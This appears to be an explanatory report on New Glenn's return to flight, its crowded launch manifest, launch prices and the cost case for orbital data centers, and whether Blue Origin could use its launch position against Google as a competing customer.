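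Blue Origin will use a crane to raise New Glenn instead of building another transporter-erector. It will join the two stages horizontally, drive the rocket to the pad and lift it upright with the crane, which will then lift the payload on top and leave the pad before launch. In *New Glenn Return to Flight*, Limp (2026) explains that the company was already developing this method for its larger rocket, so it could save time by adopting it early. Limp also expects it to allow more frequent launches, but no New Glenn has launched this way yet.

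The repairs took longer than Limp hoped. On June 1 he said workers could repair the damaged access tower in place. By the end of the month the company was assembling a crane to take the tower apart, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). Workers have since repaired and restacked the tower.

Limp had promised a flight before the end of 2026. In early November, Blue Origin told employees in a memo that the target was now January 2027 and that summer weather had caused some of the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). The company was still posting updates on the booster investigation on November 10.

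New Glenn had not flown again by early December. *1 004 secondes de feu* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Blue Origin had meanwhile run an upper-stage engine on the ground for 1,004 seconds, almost 17 minutes. The test set a record for the BE-3U and is good evidence that the engine can run for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about April's failure, which began with a temperature problem between two burns in space. NASA has also agreed to let Blue Origin test the complete upper stage at the agency's Stennis Space Center, according to *NASA to Support Blue Origin New Glenn Rocket Testing, Advance Artemis* (Low, 2026).

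### Who else wants to fly?

Before New Glenn first flew, Blue Origin said its manifest, the list of booked flights and their order, was full. The company now has many more bookings, and it also plans to launch thousands of its own satellites.

| Customer | Plans for New Glenn | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo | 24 flights for first-generation satellites, 120 for later ones | First generation due in orbit by July 2029; the 120 flights start in 2029 |
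| AST SpaceMobile | More phone satellites | Wanted to launch up to 60 satellites in 2026, not necessarily all on New Glenn |
| NASA's Moon program | Cargo landers, rovers and a lander for astronauts | First cargo lander in early 2027 |
| US government | National security and other missions | One mission with a new third stage in 2028 |
| EnduroSat | Two dedicated flights | Announced in November 2026 |
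| TeraWave (Blue Origin) | More than 5,000 communications satellites | From late 2027 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Up to 51,600 computing satellites | No date |
| Google | One dedicated flight | First quarter of 2029 |

The Moon missions alone could take at least five flights. Blue Origin is paying for the first cargo lander, Blue Moon Mark 1, which will carry some NASA instruments. Later flights are due to carry NASA's VIPER rover and two vehicles for astronauts to drive, built by Lunar Outpost and Astrolab. A larger lander, Mark 2, is supposed to carry people.

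NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in June that there was time "into 2027, before we're getting nervous", but the agency was also considering whether another rocket could carry the first lander. Before the explosion, Amazon's satellites were next in line and the lander was due to follow as early as late summer. Amazon and NASA now both want an early flight in 2027, as does AST SpaceMobile, which according to Fortune (2026) started 2026 with only seven satellites in orbit.

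Government missions are hard to count because some are secret or not yet assigned to a rocket, but there are signs of more to come. The Space Force gave Blue Origin a $78.25 million contract to prepare spacecraft for national security launches by 2028, according to Trade and Industry Development's *Blue Origin to Construct Rocket Refurbishment Facility Near New Glenn Launch Pad*. UNN's *Blue Origin хочет удешевить ракету для Луны New Glenn* (2026) reports that the third stage will also debut with a government customer. Governments can often insist on flying first, which Amazon has already complained about to the FCC.

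New Glenn would have to fly roughly 15 times a year from January 2027 through July 2029, assuming 40 flights in those 31 months: 24 for Amazon, five for the Moon program, two for EnduroSat, one for Google, and eight for AST SpaceMobile and the government. Ten TeraWave flights would raise the rate to about 19 a year. Some of these missions will probably slip past 2029, but even half as many flights would require a much faster pace than Blue Origin has managed.

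### The targets so far

Blue Origin expected to launch New Glenn six to eight times in 2025 but flew it twice. In April 2026, Limp said he would like eight to 12 launches that year and that there was "plenty of hardware" for them. The next launch is now due in January, so New Glenn will have flown only once in 2026.

New Glenn has averaged about 1.6 flights a year since its first flight. At that rate, it would fly four times between January 2027 and July 2029. At 12 a year, it would fly 31 times, enough for Amazon's 24 first-generation flights and Google's, but not for all 40 flights in the example.

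Blue Origin lost its only pad in May, so the 2026 shortfall isn't a fair guide to every later year. The company kept making rockets during the repairs and planned to store the stages, so it may be able to launch several fairly quickly once the pad works. But the shortest gap between New Glenn flights has been 157 days, and the company missed its 2025 target even without an explosion.

Blue Origin aims to fly several times a week by the end of the decade. The News International's *Blue Origin upgrades new Glenn rocket launch infrastructure to take on SpaceX* (2026) compares this goal with SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches in 2025. SpaceX took about 15 years to reach that rate after Falcon 9's first flight in 2010. Blue Origin wants to approach it within about five years of New Glenn's debut.

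### How many flights would Sunrise need?

Blue Origin's own computing satellites would require far more flights than all its announced customers put together. Suppose that every New Glenn carries 50 Sunrise satellites. The full constellation would then take

51,600 / 50 = 1,032 flights.

At 100 flights a year, this would take 10.3 years even if New Glenn carried nothing else. Blue Origin might never finish at that pace, because the oldest satellites would wear out before it launched the last ones. If they lasted five years, 100 flights a year would keep at most 25,000 in orbit.

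| Flights per year | Comparison | Time to launch 51,600 satellites | Most satellites it could keep in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | New Glenn's average so far | about 650 years | 400 |
| 12 | Top of the target for 2026 | 86 years | 3,000 |
| 100 | About two a week | 10.3 years | 25,000 |
| 165 | SpaceX's Falcon rockets in 2025 | 6.3 years | 41,250 |
| 206 | About four a week | 5 years | 51,600 |

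The last column assumes that each satellite works for exactly five years. If the satellites lasted 10 years, Blue Origin would need only 103 flights a year to maintain the constellation.

The number of satellites per flight matters just as much, and Blue Origin hasn't said how heavy they will be. New Glenn can lift up to 45 tons to low orbit, so 50 satellites could weigh no more than 900 kg each. With as much solar power per kilogram as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a 900 kg satellite would generate roughly 25 to 45 kilowatts, well short of the 120 kilowatts an Nvidia rack needs. If each Sunrise satellite carried a full rack, New Glenn might lift only 10 to 18 at a time, and the constellation would need between about 2,900 and 5,200 flights.

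### A larger rocket and more pads

The larger New Glenn, the 9x4, would reduce the number of flights. It is named for its nine booster engines and four upper-stage engines, while the current 7x2 has seven and two. Blue Origin (2025) says the 9x4 will lift more than 70 tons to low orbit and have a fairing 8.7 meters wide. Payload capacity and fairing floor area would both grow by about 55 percent. If 50 satellites fit on the current rocket, about 78 would fit on the 9x4, and Sunrise would need around 660 flights.

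*Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will be the 9x4's first customer. If the 9x4 is late, Amazon may want more launches on the smaller 7x2, the version most likely to carry Google's satellites. Blue Origin plans to fly both versions at the same time.

More launch pads would also help. Bower (2026) reported in August, in *Blue Origin doubling launch pads at LC 36 following New Glenn Explosion*, that Blue Origin is adding a second pad at Launch Complex 36. In October the company said it would upgrade its Florida facilities and add two more launch and landing pads, according to Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026). With three working pads, 100 flights a year would mean a launch from each pad every 11 days. A second pad would also protect customers like Google, since another explosion at one pad would not necessarily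 stop launches from the other.

Upper-stage production, as well as pads, limits how often New Glenn can fly. Blue Origin can reuse boosters but has to build an upper stage for every flight, so 100 flights a year would require a new one every three or four days. It is spending $600 million on an upper-stage factory. The Next Web's *Blue Origin commits another $600m to its Florida campus* argues that the upper stage has consistently lagged behind the booster and is now the main constraint. The upper stage also failed in April.

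Blue Origin is changing the rocket while trying to fly it more often. Besides the 9x4 and the third stage, it announced Northstar, a booster engine with 715,000 pounds of thrust, in November 2026. These projects could make New Glenn more capable, but they will compete for engineers and test stands with the more immediate job of flying the 7x2 reliably. A dozen uneventful flights of the current rocket would be more reassuring for Google's 2029 mission than any of the upgrades.

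### Google's place in line

Google's flight is less than 1 percent of the roughly 150 flights that Amazon, EnduroSat, Google and the Moon program plan to make on New Glenn, so it would have little effect on the manifest over several years. Its effect on the first quarter of 2029 depends on how often Blue Origin is flying by then. Google would take one of three launches that quarter if New Glenn flies 12 times a year, or one of 25 if it flies 100 times.

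Amazon will want as many of those launches as it can get before its July deadline. If New Glenn still flies about once a month and loses a launch to an accident or a Moon mission, Blue Origin will have to delay Google or Amazon. Google can more easily wait a few months, because its flight is an experiment with no known license deadline.

A delay of several months is therefore more likely than an on-time launch, especially since Google's satellites could be late too. A delay of several years would require something worse, such as another explosion or a serious problem in the next few flights. Google would then struggle to find another rocket. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) describes a worldwide shortage of launches.

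If Google wants dozens of flights, it could need much of New Glenn's launch capacity. Its 81-satellite example cluster alone would take about five to nine launches if the satellites were rack-sized. An order for 36 flights over three years would use 12 a year, as many as Blue Origin hoped to make for all its customers in 2026.

Those flights would come on top of Amazon's. Amazon's 120 new launches come to about 20 a year if spread evenly until its last FCC deadline in February 2035. They are for maintaining Leo as well as building it (Wall, 2026, *Rocket megadeal*), so Amazon may need more later. TeraWave would add 17 a year at 50 satellites per flight. With Google's 12, Blue Origin would have to launch almost every week, not counting flights for NASA, the military or AST SpaceMobile.

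At 100 flights a year, Blue Origin could serve all of these customers but would have fewer than half of its launches left for Sunrise, its own computing constellation. A large order from Google would slow Sunrise's growth unless New Glenn flew several times a week.

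## How much does the price of launch decide?

Launch has to become much cheaper before orbital data centers can compete with those on the ground, but cheap launch alone would not be enough. A New Glenn flight costs roughly $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, about 8 to 12 times the $200 that Google hopes for. Launch accounts for only about half of the extra cost of computing in orbit today, judging by the figures in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the rest comes from building satellites that wear out after about five years and nobody can repair.

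### Where the $200 threshold comes from

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching solar power with the cost of buying electricity on the ground. They measure both in dollars per kilowatt-year, the cost of having one kilowatt available for a year. For a satellite,

launch cost per kilowatt-year = (price per kilogram × mass) / (power × lifetime)

Their main example is SpaceX's 575 kg Starlink v2 mini, with about 28 kilowatts of solar power and an expected life of five years. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs

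$200 × 575 / (28 × 5) ≈ $820 per kilowatt-year.

Google's paper gives $810, because the unrounded power estimate is slightly higher.

American data centers pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and cooling and other overheads add 9 to 40 percent. Powering a kilowatt of chips for a year therefore costs about $570 to $3,000. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, the yearly launch cost per kilowatt would fall within that range, so Google's team considers the two roughly comparable. SpaceX and others often cite the same launch price as the point where launch might stop being the main obstacle to ambitious projects in space.

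With the same satellite, launch would cost as much as the cheapest electricity at about $140 per kilogram and as much as the most expensive at about $730, so the calculation doesn't single out $200. The choice of satellite matters even more. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs $1,470 per kilowatt-year for the older Starlink v1 and $7,500 for OneWeb's communications satellites, which generate little power for their weight.

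Computing satellites would probably also weigh more per kilowatt than Starlink satellites, which weigh about 20 kg per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 34 to 59 kg. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a launch price of $200 per kilogram works out to $1,600 per kilowatt-year, almost three times the cost of the cheapest electricity on the ground.

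### What the rockets cost

Blue Origin doesn't publish a price for New Glenn, but reported figures range from $68 million to $110 million per flight. The table divides each rocket's price by its full load to low orbit and then applies Google's formula to two kinds of satellite, both lasting five years.

| Rocket | Price per kilogram | Per kilowatt-year, Starlink v2 mini | Per kilowatt-year, 40 kg per kilowatt |
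|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, $74 million for 22 tons | $3,360 | $13,800 | $26,900 |
| New Glenn, $68–110 million for 45 tons | $1,510–2,440 | $6,200–10,000 | $12,100–19,600 |
| Starship, $90 million for 150 tons | $600 | $2,500 | $4,800 |
| Google's threshold | $200 | $820 | $1,600 |
| Starship, SpaceX's target | $10–100 | $41–410 | $80–800 |

Falcon 9 is probably more expensive than the table suggests. It carries at most 29 Starlink v2 mini satellites at a time, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. Together they weigh about 17 tons, which would make the price about $4,400 per kilogram. In *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, Zou and Burch report much lower figures from SpaceX's stock market filing, about $2,700 per kilogram for the first version of Falcon 9 and $1,400 for Falcon Heavy. Studies of orbital computing therefore use current launch prices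 that differ by a factor of more than two.

The space company Voyager Technologies disclosed in an annual report that one dedicated Starship launch costs it $90 million, according to Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*. That works out to $600 per kilogram if the customer fills all 150 tons. At that price, Starship would already bring a Starlink-like satellite within the range of ground electricity costs, though at the expensive end. But Starship is still making test flights. SpaceX's target of $10 to $100 per kilogram assumes that a vehicle costing about $90 million to build can fly 100 times, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*.

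Google's flight will cost more per kilogram than the launch price divided by New Glenn's maximum payload, because the rocket can carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit and Google may leave some capacity unused. If Google's satellites weigh 20 tons in total, the price will be $3,400 to $5,500 per kilogram.

To reach $200 per kilogram with a full load, a New Glenn flight would have to cost $9 million, and a flight of the larger 9x4, carrying 70 tons, about $14 million. Blue Origin designed the booster for at least 25 flights, according to its *Project Kuiper*, but it has to build a new upper stage for every flight. It studied a reusable upper stage from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved the project, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space* (2026) by the research group Forethought. Forethought concludes that New Glenn cannot get down to Starship's prices without a reusable upper stage.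 The tenfold cut in launch costs that Bezos considers necessary would bring New Glenn to $150 to $240 per kilogram, but Blue Origin has not announced a rocket that could achieve that.

### How Google expects prices to fall

Google's team bases its forecast on SpaceX's record. Each time SpaceX has doubled the total mass it has launched, its lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent. That price was $1,800 with Falcon Heavy, after SpaceX had launched about 400 tons. If the trend continues, the total mass would have to double almost ten more times for the price to reach $200. SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, which would take about 1,800 full Starships, or 180 a year for ten years.

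Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to its starting point. It also applies a trend from the Falcon rockets to a very different vehicle. But if SpaceX launched only 104,000 tons, the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram, or about $1,200 per kilowatt-year for the Starlink v2 mini.

As a check, the team also estimated that a future version of Starship would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram to fly if it threw the rocket away each time, $60 if it used each part ten times and $15 if it used each part 100 times. Most of the saving comes from the first few reuses, so Google's plan doesn't require Starship to be reused as many times as an airliner. But SpaceX still has to recover and refly the upper stage, and pass enough of the savings on to customers.

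### How many rack-sized satellites fit on one New Glenn?

A New Glenn could probably carry between 4 and 12 of Google's rack-sized satellites. The estimate uses these assumptions:

- Each satellite supplies 120 kilowatts, as much as an Nvidia Blackwell rack uses.
- The rocket can lift a quarter less to Google's orbit than its advertised 45 tons, which leaves about 34 tons.
- The structure that holds and releases the satellites takes up a tenth of that, which leaves about 30 tons.
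- Weight, not space in the fairing, sets the limit.

| Mass per kilowatt | Weight of one satellite | Satellites in 30 tons | Satellites in 45 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (Starlink V3) | 2.4 tons | 12 | 18 |
| 34 kg (Turyshev's low estimate) | 4.1 tons | 7 | 11 |
| 59 kg (Turyshev's high estimate) | 7.1 tons | 4 | 6 |

Turyshev's weights are more realistic for a first design because they include radiators and computing equipment. Each flight would therefore more likely carry 4 to 7 satellites, and Google's 81-satellite example cluster would take 12 to 21 flights.

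The last assumption has the least support. Each satellite would need about 680 square meters of solar panels and 300 square meters of radiators, based on scaling down Turyshev's one-megawatt design. Google hasn't shown how these will fit inside New Glenn's fairing.

Launch would cost between $6 million and $28 million per satellite, depending on the price of the flight and the number of satellites on board. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of computing equipment for 120 kilowatts at about $4 million, so Google would pay more to launch each rack than to buy it.

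### What owning the rocket is worth

A company that launches its own satellites pays only what the flight costs, while Google also pays the launch company's profit margin, which can be large. Live in the Future cites outside estimates that a Falcon 9 flight costs SpaceX between $15 million and $28 million. At a list price of $74 million, a customer would pay roughly 2.6 to 5 times what SpaceX spends to launch its own Starlink satellites.

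Those estimates are uncertain. New Space Economy notes that SpaceX's stock market filing doesn't give the internal cost of a Falcon 9 launch. If the estimates leave out development, factories and launch pads, which the price also has to cover, SpaceX's real profit is smaller than the gap between the price and the estimated cost.

The same gap between SpaceX's cost and its price could make a big difference to orbital computing. Google's team calculates that a Starship flight costing SpaceX $60 per kilogram would cost a customer about $240 per kilogram if SpaceX kept a margin of 75 percent, the highest estimate the team cites. A gigawatt of Starlink-like satellites weighs about 20,500 tons, so a customer would pay $3.7 billion more than SpaceX to launch it. If the satellites weighed 40 kg per kilowatt, the difference would be $7.2 billion. The customer would pay this extra amount again about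 every five years, when the satellites wear out.

SpaceX may not lower its prices just because its costs fall. Sacra's *SpaceX launch margins fuel Starlink* argues that it can set prices according to the next-best alternative. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO* reports a similar view from the consultancy Rational Futures, which doesn't expect SpaceX to charge much less than its best competitor, such as New Glenn at about $70 million. Customers might then wait years to benefit from Starship. A cheaper New Glenn would help Google even on flights it buys from SpaceX, because it would limit what SpaceX can charge.

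Blue Origin's own advantage is harder to estimate because it publishes neither its costs nor its margin. With only three flights so far, it has to spread the cost of its factories and launch pad over very few launches and may be losing money on each one. The advantage would grow with the number of flights. At 50 satellites per flight, Project Sunrise would need 1,032 launches, so every $10 million in margin that Blue Origin avoided paying per launch would save it about $10 billion in total.

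When launches are scarce, Blue Origin gives up $68 million to $110 million in revenue each time it flies its own Sunrise satellites instead of a customer's. That lost revenue is part of the cost of launching Sunrise. Owning the rocket becomes a clear advantage only when Blue Origin can fly more often than its customers need, as SpaceX does with Falcon 9.

### What would computing cost if launch were free?

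Nishball and colleagues compare two identical groups of 16 Nvidia B300 chips, one in orbit and one on the ground. Each uses 30.5 kilowatts. The orbital version costs $4.1 million to build and launch in 2026, and the ground version costs $1.4 million. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the difference.

An hour of computing on one chip costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground, with spares and downtime included. If launch were free and nothing else changed, the orbital price would fall to about $6.80, still 2.7 times the price on the ground.

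Part of the remaining gap is the cost of building the satellite, which is almost $1,000 per kilogram according to TechCrunch's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. In Turyshev's analysis, the power equipment, cooling and buildings of a data center on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. An orbital data center that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can match that only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. At today's prices, building the satellite would use up nearly all of even the highest allowance, leaving little for launch.

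Turyshev's comparison leaves out the electricity that a satellite saves. At the cheapest American rates, that electricity is worth about $2,900 per kilowatt over five years, which would raise the allowance by about $70 per kilogram. But the comparison also leaves out how much longer buildings last. Nishball and colleagues expect a data center on the ground to last 15 years and an orbital one five, so the owner of an orbital data center would have to buy three sets of satellites in the life of one building.

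Cheaper launch also doesn't remove the cost of hardware failures. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing capacity fails each year, based mainly on failures in a large Meta cluster. At that rate, without repairs, about 38 percent of the original capacity is gone after five years. Each failed chip also wastes the share of the panels and radiators that served it. Nishball and colleagues instead allow for about 20 percent spare capacity.

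The surviving chips also become outdated. Turyshev calculates that losing 10 percent of satellites a year raises the cost of the computing they deliver by 27 percent over five years. If chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year, the penalty rises to 93 percent. A data center on the ground can install the new chips in the same building. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space* suggests keeping long-lasting parts such as radiators in orbit and sending servicing craft to replace the chips. That would save mass, but the technology is still in development.

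### Radiators

Estimates of cooling costs vary widely because nobody has flown radiators of the kind and size an orbital data center would need. The International Space Station's radiators remove only 70 kilowatts of heat, about half of what one modern rack produces, and cost $340 million to $500 million, according to Nishball and colleagues. Their technology is about 30 years old.

Forethought thinks a modern carbon-fiber design could remove 13 times as much heat per kilogram, because it would be lighter and run warmer. Radiators would then weigh about 6 kg per kilowatt and make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, less than cooling costs on the ground. Turyshev assumes 12.5 kg per kilowatt. Launching the extra 6.5 kg would add about $10,000 to $16,000 per kilowatt at New Glenn's prices, but only about $650 at $100 per kilogram. Cheap launch would therefore make heavy radiators affordable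 even if Forethought is too optimistic about the design.

### The strongest case for orbital computing

Forethought makes the most detailed case that orbital data centers could become cheaper than those on the ground. It compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, assuming the computing equipment costs $25.6 billion both in orbit and on the ground.

| Scenario | Total cost | Cost without computing equipment |
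|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

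In this model, Google's $200 threshold is too high. Launch at $200 may be comparable with the cost of electricity, but the orbital data center as a whole breaks even only at around $100. Forethought estimates that Starship would reach that price if SpaceX could use each booster and upper stage about ten times. SpaceX has flown one Falcon 9 booster 33 times, but it has much less experience reusing upper stages, which return from orbit at far higher speeds than boosters reach.

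The scenarios differ in equipment weight as well as launch price. The $100 case assumes that the equipment weighs 17 percent less than equipment used on the ground, and the $50 case assumes 54 percent less.

The satellites would also have to be very cheap. In the $100 scenario, everything except the computing equipment costs $9,400 per kilowatt. If the satellite weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, like Starlink, that would be $470 per kilogram. After paying $100 per kilogram for launch, the company would have at most $370 per kilogram left to build the satellite, little more than a third of what TechCrunch reports satellites cost now. At Turyshev's 40 kg per kilowatt, it would have at most $135 per kilogram.

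SpaceX might achieve that by mass-producing satellites, as it did with Starlink. It would be harder for Blue Origin or Google, since neither has built satellites in large numbers. Forethought and Turyshev therefore disagree mostly about how light and cheap the satellites can become.

Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of the grid-connected data center, so even in Forethought's most optimistic scenario, an orbital data center is only 19 percent cheaper.

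### When could orbit compete?

In May 2026, Forethought expected orbital data centers to become competitive in three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule. Nishball and colleagues expect them to cost about 30 percent more than data centers on the ground in the early 2030s and the same around 2040. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which draws on a study funded by the European Space Agency, finds that orbital data centers are technically feasible but not yet competitive on cost.

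The later date is more convincing because cheap launch isn't enough. Satellites also have to become lighter and much cheaper to build, and companies have to find a way to cope with failed chips.

Some kinds of computing could make sense in orbit earlier. Turyshev thinks the best early use is processing data that satellites collect, because it reduces how much they must send to Earth. For customers on the ground, the most suitable jobs are those, such as large simulations, that need a lot of computing but little data. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* concludes that running trained AI models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive even with cheap launch, because links between satellites carry too little data.

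A shortage of power on the ground could also make customers willing to pay more for orbit. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. For a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, that would justify paying an extra $50 to $60 per kilogram for launch. The premium would matter if Starship cost $200 per kilogram, but it would hardly affect the decision at New Glenn's current prices.

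Chips are in short supply for now. Nishball and colleagues find that data centers and power are becoming available faster than manufacturers can make AI chips to use them, and orbital data centers would need chips from the same factories. In one scenario they model, construction on the ground peaks in 2028 while chip production keeps growing. The cost of computing in orbit then comes close to the cost on the ground by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground has become more expensive.

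## Can a launch company use its position against a customer that is also a rival?

Yes, but Blue Origin would gain little by harming Google in 2029. Its own computing satellites have no launch date, so delaying Google's mission would not bring it any customers. The risk would be greater if Google came to depend on New Glenn for dozens of flights while Blue Origin's Project Sunrise was competing for the same customers. No public antitrust order requires Blue Origin to treat Google as well as it treats its own satellite business. Google's main protections are its contract, whose terms are secret, and Blue Origin's wish to sell more launches.

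### When harming a customer pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses, delays or worsens supply to a customer to favor its own competing business. The supplier must be able to hurt the customer, which is difficult if the customer can easily buy elsewhere. It also needs a reason to do so, because it loses sales when it drives a customer away.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law with the Justice Department, uses the same test. When the defense company Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, the FTC argued that the deal gave Northrop "the incentive and ability" to harm competing missile makers by withholding motors or charging more for them.

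The incentive comes down to a comparison. Let *L* be the launch profit the supplier would lose, *V* the value of the business that the two companies are competing for, and *s* the share of that business that would move to the supplier. Harming the customer pays only if

*s* × *V* > *L*

Suppose that serving Google is worth $220 million to Blue Origin in present and future launch profit, and that the contested computing business is worth $500 million. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Blue Origin would then need to win more than 44 percent of the computing business (220 / 500) for its gain to exceed the lost launch profit.

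Most of the $220 million would have to come from future orders, because Google has ordered only one flight. If Blue Origin earned a 25 percent margin on a flight priced at $68 million to $110 million, it would make $17 million to $28 million per flight, and would need 8 to 13 flights to make $220 million. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these and other assumptions.

| Scenario | Launch profit lost | Contested business | Share Blue Origin must win |
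|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $220 million | $500 million | 44% |
| Google would never buy a second flight | $22 million | $500 million | 4% |
| Blue Origin recovers half the profit by selling the flights to others | $110 million | $500 million | 22% |
| Orbital computing is a bigger business | $220 million | $2 billion | 11% |
| Orbital computing is a smaller business | $220 million | $100 million | Never pays |
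| Harming Google also brings a 10% risk of losing $2.5 billion in profit from Amazon | $470 million | $500 million | 94% |

Blue Origin would probably win much less than 44 percent. Google could run most of the same jobs in its data centers on the ground, where computing is cheaper for now. Customers who insisted on computing in orbit could go to SpaceX. Until Blue Origin has working satellites of its own, its share would be zero, so it could not profit from damaging Google.

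Bezos's stake in Amazon hardly changes the result. Suppose that 30 percent of the contested business, worth $150 million, went to Amazon's cloud service. Bezos owns about 8 percent of Amazon, so his part would be $12 million. He owns around 90 percent of Blue Origin, so he would bear $198 million of the $220 million in lost launch profit. Counting his gain from Amazon, Blue Origin would have to win 41 percent of the contested business instead of 44 percent.

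### A shortage of rockets changes the calculation

A launch company with too few rockets may turn customers away without wanting to harm them. SpaceX, for example, used 54 percent of Falcon 9 missions for its own Starlink satellites in 2020 and about 79 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). It has recently told at least seven spacecraft companies that Falcon 9 is full until 2028 or 2029.

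Akhil Rao, an economist at the consultancy Rational Futures, told Reuters that SpaceX gives up the profit from its own satellites whenever it flies someone else's. Analysts estimate that a Starship full of Starlink satellites could bring in tens of millions of dollars more than a customer's launch. SpaceX would therefore have a reason to fly Starlink first even if none of its customers were rivals.

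Outside customers can get more flights even as Starlink's share grows. SpaceX launched 26 Falcon 9s in 2020, about 12 of them for customers other than Starlink. If it launches about 165 in 2026, as it did in 2025, the 21 percent not used for Starlink will be about 35 flights. Demand has grown faster, and the companies' complaints are partly about SpaceX's planned switch from Falcon 9 to Starship.

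Blue Origin could face the same choice once its TeraWave and Sunrise satellites are ready to fly. As long as New Glenn has more customers than flights, Blue Origin can also resell a slot that Google gives up, so lost launch revenue is a weaker deterrent, as the 22 percent in the table shows.

### How Blue Origin could harm Google

Raising prices is the most obvious method. The price of the 2029 flight is presumably fixed, but Blue Origin could charge more for later ones. Google's 81-satellite example cluster might take 12 to 21 flights, so an extra $20 million per flight would add $240 million to $420 million. Blue Origin would collect that money even if it won no computing customers from Google. Any supplier with few competitors is tempted to charge more, so a high price would not be good evidence that Blue Origin was trying to hold back a rival.

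Google would find it hard to prove that Blue Origin had delayed a launch on purpose. New Glenn has missed its launch targets even when Blue Origin had strong reasons to meet them, so a deliberate three-month delay would look much like an ordinary one. Meanwhile, Google's chips would age in storage. Blue Origin would also risk little with a short delay, because Google would be unlikely to abandon a nearly finished mission over it.

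Blue Origin could also fly its own satellites first. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over outside customers and additional government contracts. Blue Origin has published no comparable policy. Competition for flight slots will probably be intense in early 2029 even if Blue Origin launches none of its own satellites.

The last method is to use what Blue Origin learns while preparing the launch. Besides the weight and schedule of Google's satellites, its engineers will need to know how the solar panels and radiators fold and how much vibration the satellites can take. Blue Origin has to solve these same problems for Sunrise, whose design is unfinished. If Google discusses later flights, Blue Origin will also learn how quickly Google plans to expand. But a launch company doesn't need to know how a TPU works, how Google's software steers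 the cluster or how well the chips perform in orbit.

The 44 percent calculation does not apply to misuse of information, because Blue Origin could keep launching for Google, lose no revenue and still use the information to design a better satellite. Some of its new investors also compete with Google: OpenAI in AI models, Nvidia in chips and Amazon in cloud computing. There is no sign that any of them will see Google's data, but a careful contract would prohibit it.

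### What protects Google

After the first flight, Google's best protection is the threat of moving its later satellites to another company. That threat is weaker before then, because satellites designed for New Glenn may not fit on a smaller rocket. Switching to ULA's Vulcan would be hard, since that rocket was out of service from February 2026 until at least August and uses Blue Origin's engines. Starship may be the only alternative large enough, and its maker, SpaceX, is also a rival to Google.

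A contract could deal with most of these risks. It could set payments for delays, let Google cancel for a refund, fix prices for later flights, and limit which Blue Origin employees may see Google's designs. It could also say whose satellites go first if two are ready at once. That promise would be particularly valuable, because a late launch alone wouldn't show that Blue Origin had favored itself. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether their agreement includes any of these terms.

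Other customers would notice if Blue Origin treated Google badly. Amazon has the most reason to care, because Blue Origin's TeraWave may compete with Amazon's Leo network. Amazon's order for 120 launches could be worth more than $10 billion, which at a 25 percent margin would bring Blue Origin at least $2.5 billion in profit. A 10 percent chance of losing that order would mean an expected loss of at least $250 million, more than Blue Origin earns from Google in the example. The risk may be smaller, since Amazon has few other places to buy so many launches.

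### What happened when rivals bought launches

SpaceX has repeatedly sold launches to competitors of Starlink. In early 2024 Musk told employees that SpaceX had flown or agreed to fly satellites for Amazon, Telesat, OneWeb and Globalstar. "And we treat everyone fairly," he added, according to The Star's *Elon Musk dominates space launch. Rivals are calling foul* (2024).

OneWeb is the best test because it was desperate. It lost its Russian rockets in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, with its internet constellation unfinished. SpaceX agreed within weeks to launch its satellites and made the first launch that December. SpaceX could have refused and left a competitor stuck. But refusing might not have won it many of OneWeb's customers, because OneWeb sold mainly to businesses, telephone companies and governments, while Starlink was growing by selling to households.

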